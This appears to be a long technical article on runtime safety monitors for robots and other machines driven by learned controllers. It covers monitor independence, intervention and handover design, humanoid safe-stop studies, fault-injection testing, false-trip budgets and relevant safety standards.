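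Intel's motor drive example uses two different monitors on one chip, one running on the processor and the other in programmable logic. Both calculate the motor's speed and compare their results, and either can cut power to the motor if it runs too fast. Because the whole chip could fail at once, the design also includes external safety logic with a watchdog and a temperature monitor. The example simulates this logic on the same chip for convenience, but Intel says a real product needs a physically separate device.

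| Design | What the monitor has of its own | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| E-Gas level 2 | Software | Usually the processor, clock and power supply |
| E-Gas level 3 | Chip and shut-off path | Sometimes the chip that supplies power |
| A330 monitoring channel | Processor, memory, clock, power supply and software team | Specification and flight data units |
| TAIGA | Circuits that the controller's processor cannot access | The chip, in the one-chip version |
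| Virginia Tech drone monitor | Circuits on an FPGA | Possibly sensors |
| Janus | Protected memory and direct sensor readings | Processor, clock, power supply and target positions |
| NVIDIA's safety island, as the company describes it | Processor, power, clocks, inputs and outputs | The physical chip |

On a machine that can injure someone, the device that enforces the final limits on torque and speed should have its own chip, clock, power supply and cut-off switch. An isolated area on the controller's chip is better suited to complex checks that need a lot of data.

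### The gap between check and execution

A separate monitor can still fail if the command changes after the check. GEdgeBot, a wheeled service robot from *Compute Regeneration through Re-Productization* (Luo, Sun and Wang, 2026), has this weakness. It is built around a retired AI computer, which runs the robot's vision and speech models and decides when to turn. The computer sends each decision to a microcontroller, which produces the electrical pulses that drive the motors.

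The split makes the robot safer if the main computer crashes. Each command specifies a fixed number of pulses, and the microcontroller stops the motors after the last one, so a robot that is turning during the crash finishes that turn and stops.

The main computer's software limits each turn of the body to 25 pulses, but the microcontroller accepts any 16-bit number, up to 65,535. At 43 milliseconds per pulse, 25 pulses take 1.08 seconds and 65,535 take about 47 minutes. Luo and colleagues derived these times from the source code, not from measurements of a moving robot.

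One flipped bit could keep the robot turning for more than 23 minutes. Flipping the highest bit of the number 25 changes it to 32,793. The message has fixed bytes at its start and end but no checksum over the number between them, so the microcontroller would not detect the change. A monitor on the main computer would also miss it, because it would have approved the original 25.

That monitor might also be unable to stop the turn. According to Luo and colleagues' analysis of the code, the microcontroller stores messages that arrive while the body is turning and discards them when the turn ends. A stop command sent during a 23-minute turn would probably not interrupt it. The robot also has no watchdog that could end the turn early.

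To close such a gap, the monitor can sit between the controller and the motor and pass on only the commands it approves. Every command then has to wait for the check, and a broken monitor stops the machine. Alternatively, the monitor can read the commands in parallel and cut the power when it detects a bad one. This does not delay normal commands, but a bad command acts on the motor until the power is cut. With a 1.4-millisecond check and 20 milliseconds for signalling and cut-off, a carriage accelerating from rest at 2 m/s² would move about half a millimetre in that time.

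For GEdgeBot, the simplest fix is to enforce the 25-pulse limit in the microcontroller and add a checksum to each message. Neither would help if the microcontroller failed with the motors running, but a separate timer on the body motors' power supply could. A normal turn lasts at most 1.08 seconds and the main computer then waits 1.2 seconds for the robot to settle, so the timer could cut the power after 1.5 seconds of continuous turning without interrupting normal use.

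## Deciding what happens when the monitor intervenes

Cutting the power works for GEdgeBot because a wheeled robot without power stops and stays upright. A walking robot would fall over, and an aircraft needs its control surfaces to keep working, so machines like these need a different intervention.

| Intervention | What it needs | Machines it suits | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | A machine that is safe without power | Conveyors, wheeled robots, arms with brakes | A walking robot falls, or a raised load drops |
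| Hold the last safe command | A command that stays safe while the monitor holds it | Slow processes, arms that follow target angles | A held torque keeps accelerating the machine |
| Alter the command as little as possible | A barrier function and accurate measurements of the surroundings | Arms and vehicles that move around obstacles | The correction takes a learned controller into unfamiliar states |
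| Hand over to a backup controller | A backup that can recover the plant from its present state | Aircraft, walking robots | The recovery manoeuvre is wrong for the moment |

### What can go wrong with each

Cutting the power depends on the least equipment. A spring can open the switch and apply a brake, and the machine then stays safe without electricity or software. But some machines are safe without power only for a while. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues simulate an artificial pancreas whose backup controller switches off the insulin pump, the strongest action available to it. A patient who gets no insulin for hours will develop dangerously high blood sugar, so the designer also has to limit how long the pump stays off.

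Whether a monitor can hold the last safe command depends on what the command specifies. An arm that holds its last target angle moves there and stays, but a carriage that holds its last torque keeps accelerating. At 2 m/s², it gains 0.2 m/s every 100 milliseconds. A stored sequence of commands that ends in a standstill, as in the design by Mehmood and colleagues, avoids this problem as long as nothing new gets in the way.

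A monitor can alter the command as little as possible, as a barrier function does. This lets the machine carry on with its task, but the monitor needs a fallback for when no permitted command exists.

A backup controller can itself cause an accident. Hobbs and colleagues list three requirements for the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a recovery at the wrong moment could be fatal. If the navigation system failed, for example, the automatic manoeuvre might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore stays inactive when a subsystem it relies on has failed, during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly. It cannot prevent a collision with the ground at those times.

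Unnecessary recoveries matter too. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

### The fail-passive gap

Machine safety standards generally assume that a machine is safe once it has no power. Ding and colleagues call the mismatch between this assumption and walking robots the "fail-passive gap". A walking robot's safe state is standing still and balancing, which it can do only while its balancing software keeps working.

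One study of the gap used a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried small cubes between two stations in a partly enclosed cell. If a person crossed the light curtain on the open side, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless stop command. The table shows how long each stage took and whether engineers can assess it with established safety methods.

| Stage | Time | Established methods apply |
|---|---|---|
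| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms | Yes |
| Safety input reads the signal | 4–10 ms | Yes |
| Safety controller decides | 15–40 ms | Yes |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms, with a timeout of up to 192 ms | Yes |
| Robot's computer processes the message | 5–20 ms | No |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 0.3–1.0 s | No |

The longest times add up to about 1.1 seconds if the message arrives within 39 milliseconds. If the message is lost and the robot stops only when the timeout expires, the total is closer to 1.3 seconds. A person walking towards the robot covers 25 cm in the extra time.

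The last two stages take about 90% of the 1.1 seconds, and they are the ones that Ding and colleagues could measure but not certify. Certification requires a figure for how often a stage fails dangerously, as well as how long it takes. In a Siemens reference design for ordinary machinery, two heavy-duty relays cut the power, and that stage fails dangerously about once in 690 million hours. Nobody has an equivalent figure for the software that balances the humanoid, and the robot's onboard computer is not safety-rated.

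The researchers also interrupted the robot's communications in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but twelve successes in twelve trials are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 22%, at the 95% confidence level.

Stopping a legged robot too abruptly can push it beyond what its balance controller can correct. If the monitor commands a stop while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still. The safety distance around the robot therefore has to allow for a stop that begins mid-step.

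### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

If a stop can fail, the monitor must predict whether it will work from the robot's current state. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to do this. Their backup controller brings a G1 to an upright stance with its arms in a default posture. They triggered it at thousands of moments in a simulated task in which the robot picked up, carried and put down an object.

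About 28% of the stops started at evenly sampled moments failed, mostly while the robot was picking up or placing the object. In a typical failure, the legs stayed still but the arms hit something on their way back to the default posture. The backup controller had no information about the surroundings. Leaving the arms where they were might have avoided many of these collisions.

The network can trigger the stop before the robot enters a state from which stopping would fail. At its most cautious setting, it detected 99.4% of unsafe states but wrongly flagged 38% of safe ones. At its most permissive, it detected 82% of unsafe states and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones. Hard braking can tip a robot whose feet don't slip, and on a floor with more grip than the simulated training floors, the share of unsafe states the network detected fell from 89% to 75%.

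Sun and colleagues argue that recognising over 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, the second of four safety integrity levels. That is doubtful, because a score on simulated states does not measure how often the computer or its sensors will fail. Three of these researchers also worked on the humanoid feasibility study, which more cautiously concludes that such a monitor reduces risk but does not by itself provide a certifiable argument.

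*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) adds a second option for when an upright stop looks impossible. The robot switches to damping, in which its joints resist movement, and falls less violently. The system estimates the probability that an upright stop will succeed and how close the robot is to falling. It approves the stop only if both estimates have been acceptable for the last five readings.

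In 16,161 simulated trials, the upright stop would have failed 797 times. The system approved only 31 of those attempts, but it also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. If every robot that switches to damping falls, the system raises the number of falls from 797 to 2,288, and it reduces harm only if a failed stop does at least three times as much damage as a damped fall. Long and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of fall, and they describe their damping method as intentionally simple.

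Limiting the robot's speed may be better protection. In a larger set of simulations that started from recorded human movements, over 94% of stops at speeds below 2 m/s succeeded, and the robot could recover up to a limit of around 2 to 3 m/s. The researchers also tried five movements on a real G1, 30 times each. The stop failed 28 times during the hardest movement and one to three times during each of the three easiest. They inferred these failures from the system's own estimates because they had not recorded the robot's posture.

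### Handing back control

A monitor that returns control as soon as the plant is safe may have to take over again almost immediately, because the controller that caused the problem has not changed. Engineers call this rapid switching "chattering". According to Hobbs and colleagues, it can wear out actuators and interrupt other components, and passengers may find the interventions abrupt.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. Nesti and colleagues built a pendulum monitor that worked this way.

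Phan and colleagues derive both conditions for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s and braking of 1.6 m/s². The backup takes over if the next command would bring an obstacle closer than

safety gap + braking distance + sensor allowance

At top speed, that is 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.41 m. To get control back, the network needs enough extra room for five control steps of 0.1 seconds at full speed:

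0.41 m + 5 × 0.8 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.81 m

Even if the network then drives straight at the obstacle, the backup will not have to intervene for at least four steps. For the artificial pancreas, the monitor instead simulates the network's next ten steps and returns control only if none of them would trigger another takeover.

The F-16 system returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground, because the pilot needs to keep flying. But some machines should not return control automatically. The humanoid's safety controller waits for an operator to clear the cell and confirm a reset, because someone might still be inside and machine safety standards forbid automatic restarts after an emergency stop.

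Repeated handovers also give a faulty controller more chances to get a dangerous command past the monitor. If the controller issues one such command each time it regains control, and the monitor has an independent 1% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is just over 50% after 69 handovers. A designer can limit this risk by counting interventions and locking the controller out after a few.

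### Retraining the network while the backup is in control

In the original Simplex architecture, a controller that issued an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until a person switched it back on. The Neural Simplex design of Phan and colleagues retrains the network before returning control to it:

1. The backup controller runs the plant.
2. The network keeps proposing commands, but the plant does not carry them out.
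3. A simulation works out where each proposed command would have led.
4. The training program penalises commands that would have been unrecoverable and rewards those that would have performed well.

The program learns from the network's own proposals because training it to copy the backup could make it equally cautious and slow.

The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 rover runs, and these takeovers provided about 71,000 retraining updates. The researchers tested the network without its monitor from 1,000 starting points, before and after retraining. Retraining cut the number of runs with an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because retraining concentrated on situations the rover got into.

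The retrained network still made unrecoverable errors in 0.8% of runs in the same obstacle field it had trained on, so it still needed the monitor. An assessor would also need a record of every update.

### When a correction leads to unfamiliar states

A small change to a command can have a large effect on a learned controller. Suppose a filter steers a robot's arm around a box. The cameras now show the arm in a place it never reached during training, so the network's next command may be poor. The filter can keep correcting the arm and prevent every collision without the robot finishing its task.

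Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this on a real Franka arm using π0.5 and another vision-language-action model, GR00T N1.5. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle blocking the direct route. A barrier filter changed the commands when necessary to keep the gripper away from the obstacle.

The table shows the share of the 20 attempts for each combination that completed the task without a collision. Each model trained on 200 demonstrations per task.

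| Demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge | GR00T N1.5, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route only | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct route only | Yes | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied routes, no obstacle in the way | Yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Several routes around an obstacle | Yes | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The models trained on direct routes hit the obstacle in every attempt without the filter and in none with it. However, π0.5 nearly always failed to finish the task when the filter was on. Without the filter, π0.5 completed 30% of the sponge attempts and 45% of the drawer attempts.

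The remedy was to replace 150 of the 200 demonstrations with more varied ones. Even demonstrations of curved and offset routes without obstacles helped greatly, so engineers do not have to predict which obstacles the robot will meet. The filter was still necessary after retraining. Without it, the retrained π0.5 models avoided collisions in only 65% to 80% of attempts at the sponge task, and in only 35% to 50% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

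A monitor can also change the robot's speed but not its path. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) brake the robot along the route its network has planned, so that it stays in positions like those the network was trained on. They report up to 68% better task success than with filters that react to each command, such as barrier functions. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) applies the same idea to cars. Its filter can change acceleration but not steering, since a steering correction could push the car towards the next lane.

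Braking works well when the obstacle is a person who will soon walk away, but it cannot get an arm past a box that stays in place, as the box did in every attempt by Huang and colleagues. A designer who expects fixed obstacles therefore needs a filter that can change the path and a network trained on the detours.

### When a controller comes to rely on the monitor

Engineers sometimes keep the override active during training so that the controller cannot damage anything while it learns. The controller may then never learn to stay safe without the override. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers in simulation to find out how often this happens. They found that it happened sometimes, depending partly on the random numbers used in training.

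The table gives success rates for one training method and one type of override. The override decided when to intervene by simulating a backup controller. Some controllers lost points during training each time the override intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with override | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Balancing a pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
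| Docking a spacecraft in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking a spacecraft in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking a spacecraft in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking a spacecraft in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The penalty made controllers less likely to rely on the override but did not always prevent it. Success rates can also hide this reliance. In a two-dimensional docking task with another override, which used a safe region computed in advance, controllers docked about equally often with and without the override. But without the override, controllers trained without the penalty broke a safety limit on about 155 steps per run, compared with about one for those trained with it.

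The training record after an intervention also affects what the controller learns. If the training program records the override's command as though the controller had issued it, the controller doesn't learn to avoid its own unsafe command. Phan and colleagues compared this method with one that penalises the unsafe command and ends the run. In 1,000 pendulum tests, controllers trained on the override's commands issued an unrecoverable command every time, while those trained with the penalty never did.

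Training with an override can still be worthwhile. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing both the override and its penalty made learned controllers worse at all three simulated tasks. Because the experiment removed both at once, it does not show which of the two helped. The paper treats the override as a safety floor that the controller can use in operation.

This arrangement is risky if the override is also the machine's last protection. Suppose again that the monitor misses 1% of dangerous commands. If the controller has learned to rely on the monitor and sends a dangerous command once an hour instead of once every 1,000 hours, one gets through about every 100 hours instead of every 100,000, even though the monitor's miss rate hasn't changed.

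## Testing the monitor and judging it fit for use

The 1% miss rate in that example would have to come from tests. Counting missed faults is not enough, because a monitor that trips at every reading misses none. Before engineers measure what the monitor catches, they therefore need to decide how often it may stop the machine when nothing is wrong.

### Setting a false-trip budget

The acceptable rate of false trips depends on the consequences of a stop. If an operator needs five minutes to check the cell and restart an arm, one false trip in 100 hours wastes 0.08% of the working time, and one an hour wastes 8%. For a walking robot that may fall whenever it stops, the falls matter more than the lost time.

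The next step is to convert the budget into a rate per decision. The surgical robot monitor that Zhang and colleagues tested makes 15,850 decisions an hour. To trip falsely only once in 100 hours, it would need a false-positive rate of

1 ÷ (15,850 × 100) ≈ 0.0000006

or about 6 in 10 million decisions. This treats the decisions as independent. In practice, one disturbance may push several neighbouring decisions over the threshold but cause only one stop, so the machine would stop somewhat less often than the calculation predicts. Separate checks have to share the budget. If any of four checks can stop the machine, each may trip falsely only once in 400 hours.

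Urbina and colleagues recommend stating the average time between false alarms instead of the false alarm rate per decision, because a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often decisions are made. At 15,850 decisions an hour, a rate of 0.1% produces a false alarm about every four minutes.

Most of a monitor's trips may be false even if it meets its budget. If a dangerous fault occurs once in 1,000 hours and a false trip once in 100, ten out of eleven trips are false. Operators may then start resetting the machine without looking for a cause.

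Confirming the budget takes a long recording. Engineers need about 300 hours of fault-free operation with no trips, or about 470 hours with one trip, to show with 95% confidence that false trips occur less than once in 100 hours. Ten identical robots could record the 300 hours by running for 30 hours each, provided their work is as varied as the real job.

### Why a high ranking score is not enough

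Studies of fault detectors often compare them by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a detector scores a faulty sample above a healthy one. AUC makes comparison easy because it needs no threshold, but a monitor that stops a machine must have one.

A monitor can have a high AUC without having a usable threshold. Suppose it scores 99% of healthy samples below every faulty sample and the other 1%, perhaps from sharp but harmless movements, above every faulty sample. Its AUC is 0.99. But any threshold low enough to catch a fault also trips on that 1% of healthy samples, or about 160 times an hour at 15,850 decisions an hour, and any threshold high enough to avoid those trips catches no faults.

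For this reason, Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the AUC as a measure of performance in deployment. An assessor should instead look at the share of faults the monitor detects at the threshold that meets the false-trip budget.

### Injecting faults

Once the threshold is fixed, testers can inject faults and record how the monitor responds. For a learned controller, the faults should include errors in the network's behaviour as well as hardware failures.

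| Fault | How to inject it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted weights | Flip bits in the memory that holds the network | Whether the limits hold when the network computes the wrong function |
| Frozen output | Repeat the last command while the heartbeat continues | Checks other than the watchdog |
| Delayed output | Hold back each command by 20, 50 or 200 ms | Watchdog timing and look-ahead checks |
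| False sensor data | Add a jump, a slow drift or noise to a reading | Whether the same false reading misleads the monitor |
| Plausible wrong command | Replay commands from another situation | Context rules, look-ahead checks and effect monitors |

A flipped bit in a weight can have a huge effect or almost none. If a network stores the weight 0.5 as a standard 32-bit number, flipping one bit turns it into a 39-digit number, while flipping another changes it by less than one part in a million.

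Testers should count only the faults that change a command. If about 7% of faults lead to a wrong result, as on the unprotected chip that Tedeschi and colleagues simulated, 300 injected faults would produce only about 20 wrong results for the monitor to catch. A tester who wanted 300 wrong results would have to inject about 4,300 faults.

Commands that look plausible but are wrong for the situation are the closest substitute for unforeseen behaviour by a learned controller. For example, a tester could record the commands a network sends to swing a robot arm across an empty bench, then replay them with a dummy leaning over the bench. Because the network produced these commands, they should pass any check based on its usual behaviour.

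The injection method can make a fault easier to detect, for example by leaving a trace in the data that a real fault would not. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues ran three controls in which they injected faults of size zero, restored the clean values after an injection, and shuffled the labels that marked samples as faulty. The detector fell to chance level each time, which suggests that it was responding to the faults themselves.

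#### Real machines and simulations

Urbina and colleagues judge data from real plants best for counting false alarms and simulation best for trying out attacks. A physical testbed falls between the two. On their water treatment testbed, they could not try attacks that switch a pump rapidly on and off, because these would have damaged the pump.

Car suppliers also use virtual prototypes, which are simulated circuit boards that run the real software. These let testers create short circuits and other faults that are hard to produce on real hardware. In *Efficient Fault Injection Methods for Safety Software Testing Based on Virtual Prototypes*, Mbarek, Selvaraj and colleagues, from Bosch and Infineon, used one to test E-Gas monitoring software for an engine controller.

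A fault injected into a model can test only what the model includes. This model lacked the circuit that detects errors in one of the chip's memories, so the engineers triggered the circuit's alarm signal themselves. That tests whether the software reacts to the alarm, but not whether the hardware would raise it. The processor model's timing was also only a little over 90% accurate, so testers would need to confirm any detection delays on the real chip.

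#### What to record

For each fault that changes a command, testers should record when it began, when the monitor tripped and how far the machine deviated before reaching a safe state. They should compare the slowest response, not the average, with the time to hazard. The average leaves out missed faults, which have no detection delay, so it can make a poor monitor look fast. Testers should also start faults at different points in the task, because a stop that works with an empty arm may fail with a loaded one.

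### Stalls hidden behind the final output

During a test, engineers can also take readings from inside the controller that the finished monitor will not have. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference these readings can make. It studies a circuit that helps select which collisions the Belle II particle physics experiment records. Data passes through four stages, one of them a neural network, in 1.8 microseconds. The circuit drives no actuator, but a robot's network running on such a chip could stall in a similar way.

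In simulation, the researchers flipped 1,442,840 bits across 211,245 signals and looked for stalls and unreadable output. The existing checks covered only the network stage and the final output. The researchers then reanalysed the same runs with added checks on the links between stages. Data normally crosses each link about every 125 nanoseconds, so they treated 2 microseconds without data as a stall.

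The table shows the average time before the checks registered a failure, with faults arriving at the same rate in each row.

| Location of the faults | Existing checks | With checks between stages |
|---|---|---|
| Whole circuit | 110.4 µs | 44.1 µs |
| Preprocessing | 142.0 µs | 30.3 µs |
| Neural network | 102.6 µs | 46.8 µs |
| Postprocessing | 147.5 µs | 59.5 µs |
| Output link | 108.8 µs | 108.8 µs |

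The failures were the same in both columns, but the additional checks detected many of them sooner. For faults in preprocessing, the difference was 79%. The existing checks never identified a stall in that stage as a stall, and detected only the unreadable output or exceeded time limit that followed. The additional checks did not improve detection of faults in the output link because they all came before it.

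Even the additional checks wrongly located the stall at the network's output in a third of the runs with postprocessing faults, because a stall in postprocessing also holds up the network before it.

Testing one fault per run across every signal would have taken about 488 days, so the researchers injected many faults per run, at a rate far above real radiation. The resulting times can be used to compare checks, but not to predict how often the circuit will fail in service. The study also did not look for readable outputs with wrong values, which are the main concern for a device that checks commands.

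### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a monitor catches all 300 of the faults that changed a command. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of catching them all would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. For a test with no misses, dividing 3 by the number of faults gives this limit approximately.

Any misses increase the number of tests needed to support the same conclusion.

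| Misses during the test | Faults needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Faults needed to show a miss rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | About 6,290 |

Testers have to choose the number of faults in advance, because they are more likely to pass a bad monitor if they keep adding tests until the total looks good enough.

The result also applies only to faults like those injected, in the same proportions. If 270 of the 300 faults were out-of-range commands and 30 were plausible wrong commands, the test shows only that the miss rate for plausible wrong commands is below about 10%. Repeating the same fault at the same moment 300 times may provide little more evidence than testing it once.

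Counting injected faults can overstate the sample size. In the Belle II study, Sotiropoulos and colleagues injected 332,717 faults into the whole circuit over 5,908 runs. Each run had one outcome, so the sample size was 5,908, which gives a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points.

### The worst error that stays undetected

No sample of faults can include a mistake that nobody has thought of. An engineer can partly address this by calculating the largest error the monitor could miss, whatever its cause.

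Urbina and colleagues propose this approach because detection rates depend so heavily on which attacks the researchers choose. Crude attacks can give a detection rate of 100%, and attacks designed to stay just below the threshold give 0%. They instead plot the worst undetected deviation against the average time between false alarms:

1. Choose a threshold.
2. Run the plant without faults and divide the running time by the number of false alarms.
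3. Find the largest deviation that can build up in a fixed period without an alarm.
4. Repeat with other thresholds and plot the results.

Suppose a monitor reads a position sensor 1,000 times a second and trips when a reading differs from its expected value by more than a set threshold. Assume the sensor's noise is independent from reading to reading and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The threshold is then roughly the largest lasting error that the monitor can miss.

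| Threshold | Average time between false trips |
|---|---|
| 4 mm | 16 seconds |
| 5 mm | 29 minutes |
| 6 mm | 141 hours |

Only the 6 mm threshold keeps false trips to one in 100 hours or fewer. If a lasting error of 6 mm is harmless, the monitor is good enough. If 5 mm could injure someone, no threshold meets both requirements, and the designer needs a better sensor or a different check. Real noise often has more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so engineers should measure the false-trip rate as well as calculate it.

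The choice of test also affects how much error can go undetected in the worst case. Suppose a monitor predicts each reading from the previous one, so that small errors can build up. A 10 mm limit on single residuals allows an error of nearly 10 mm at every step, or nearly 500 mm after 50 steps. A cumulative test with an allowance of 2 mm per step and an alarm threshold of 20 mm allows 2 mm at every step plus 20 mm once, or 120 mm after 50 steps.

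Urbina and colleagues compared the two types of test on their water tank, using 20 undetected attacks that lasted about 40 minutes each. The tank would overflow if the real level rose 0.3 m above the reported one. With a limit on single residuals, only very low thresholds prevented an overflow, and they caused many false alarms. The cumulative test prevented it at a setting that gave a false alarm about every 170 minutes.

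About three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation might be tolerable for an alert to an operator, but not for a device that stops the plant. The rate is also uncertain because it is based on so few alarms. The true average time between false alarms could be anywhere from about one hour to 13 hours.

A learned controller's outputs are not normally chosen to evade its monitor, so the worst case will usually be pessimistic, but using it avoids having to guess what the network will do. The monitor must still measure the right quantity, because an arm can hit a person without any error in its torques.

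### Testing the monitor itself

Some faults in a monitor, such as a broken wire that cuts the power, are obvious because they stop the machine. Others, such as welded relay contacts or a limit changed by a memory error, stay hidden until the monitor has to act. Testers should inject both kinds of fault before the machine enters service. After that, technicians need to run periodic proof tests, which look for hidden faults.

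The best proof test covers the whole chain. With the machine in a safe position, a technician sends the monitor a bad command and confirms that the motor loses power. Automatic self-tests usually cover less. In the engine controller that Mbarek and colleagues modelled, a switch periodically pulls a sensor input down to zero volts so that software can check the reading. NVIDIA says its robotics module can test the logic and memory across its main chip. Neither test would reveal a welded relay outside the chip.

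Faults accumulate for the life of the machine if a proof test cannot find them. Suppose again that a monitor fails silently once in 100,000 hours on average, and that the machine runs continuously for ten years.

| Proof test | Share of hidden faults it finds | Time the monitor is out of action |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | All | About 4% |
| Yearly | 90% | About 8% |
| Daily | 90% | About 4% |

A daily test that misses a tenth of the hidden faults is therefore no better than a complete test once a year. A sensible plan combines automatic tests at every start with a complete test at longer intervals.

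### What the standards ask for

Under IEC 61508, a function in continuous use at safety integrity level 2 must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years. No practical test of one machine can show this, so engineers calculate the rate from failure data for the components.

ISO 13849, a standard for machinery, uses performance levels instead, and its level d covers the same range of failure rates. It also sorts designs into categories. In category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function. Engineers validate the design by analysis and add tests when the analysis is inconclusive.

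The hardware part of ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, applies to programmable chips such as FPGAs as well as fixed ones (ISO, 2018). At the strictest level, its targets allow at most 1% of the safety-related hardware's failure rate to come from single faults that directly defeat the safety function, and at most 10% of the remainder to come from faults that stay hidden.

These rates apply to components that break. A network can be badly trained without any component breaking, so engineers cannot use them to estimate how often such a network will issue a dangerous command. IEC 61508 deals with design mistakes separately, through requirements on how engineers develop and check a system.

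The third edition of IEC 61508 will add several requirements that matter for monitors. IEC (2026) lists new rules on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures in the hardware part, and new requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) in the software part. IEC also says that the general part clarifies how the standard's scope treats AI and sets levels of independence for the people who carry out safety assurance. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

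F3269 from ASTM (2021), a standard for aircraft, describes an arrangement almost identical to an output monitor with a backup controller. It sets requirements for the safety monitor, the switch, the recovery function and the component that manages their inputs. One appendix gives an example timing requirement, and another describes an autopilot based on machine learning. The standard is intended to let developers upgrade the unverified controller after certification with little new approval work. However, it does not cover the integration of hardware and software, so an assessor needs other evidence that the monitor and the controller do not share a clock or power supply.

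ISO/IEC TS 22440 will address AI in safety systems. According to DIN, the German standards body, its first part covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for developing one, and conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe. A hardware output monitor belongs to the last group. An earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), covers the same three uses but describes methods instead of setting requirements.

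| Standard | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Second edition (2010) is current; final voting on the third closed on 13 November 2026 |
| ISO 13849 | Fourth edition of Part 1 dates from 2023 |
| ISO 26262 | Second edition dates from 2018; ISO lists the hardware part for revision |
| ASTM F3269 | 2021 edition is active |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development; ISO/IEC closed comments on a draft of Part 3 on 11 April 2026 |

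### Questions for an assessor

- Which hazard does each limit guard against, and who checked the list of hazards?
- How soon after the first unsafe command could the machine become dangerous, and what is the monitor's longest possible response time?
- How many hours of fault-free operation support the claimed false-trip rate, and did they include the machine's most abrupt normal movements?
- How many injected faults of each kind changed a command, and how many of those did the monitor miss?
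- What is the largest error that could last without a trip, and what harm could it do?
- What do the monitor and the controller share, including sensors, power, design tools and the specification?
- Can any fault in the controller keep the actuator powered after the monitor trips?
- What happens if the monitor trips at the worst moment of the task?
- Did the last proof test cut the power to the actuator, and which faults could it not have found?
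- Which limits depend on how the present network behaves, and who will recheck them after retraining?
- How often does the monitor intervene in service, and does anyone investigate each intervention?
- Are the people who judged the monitor independent of the team that built it?
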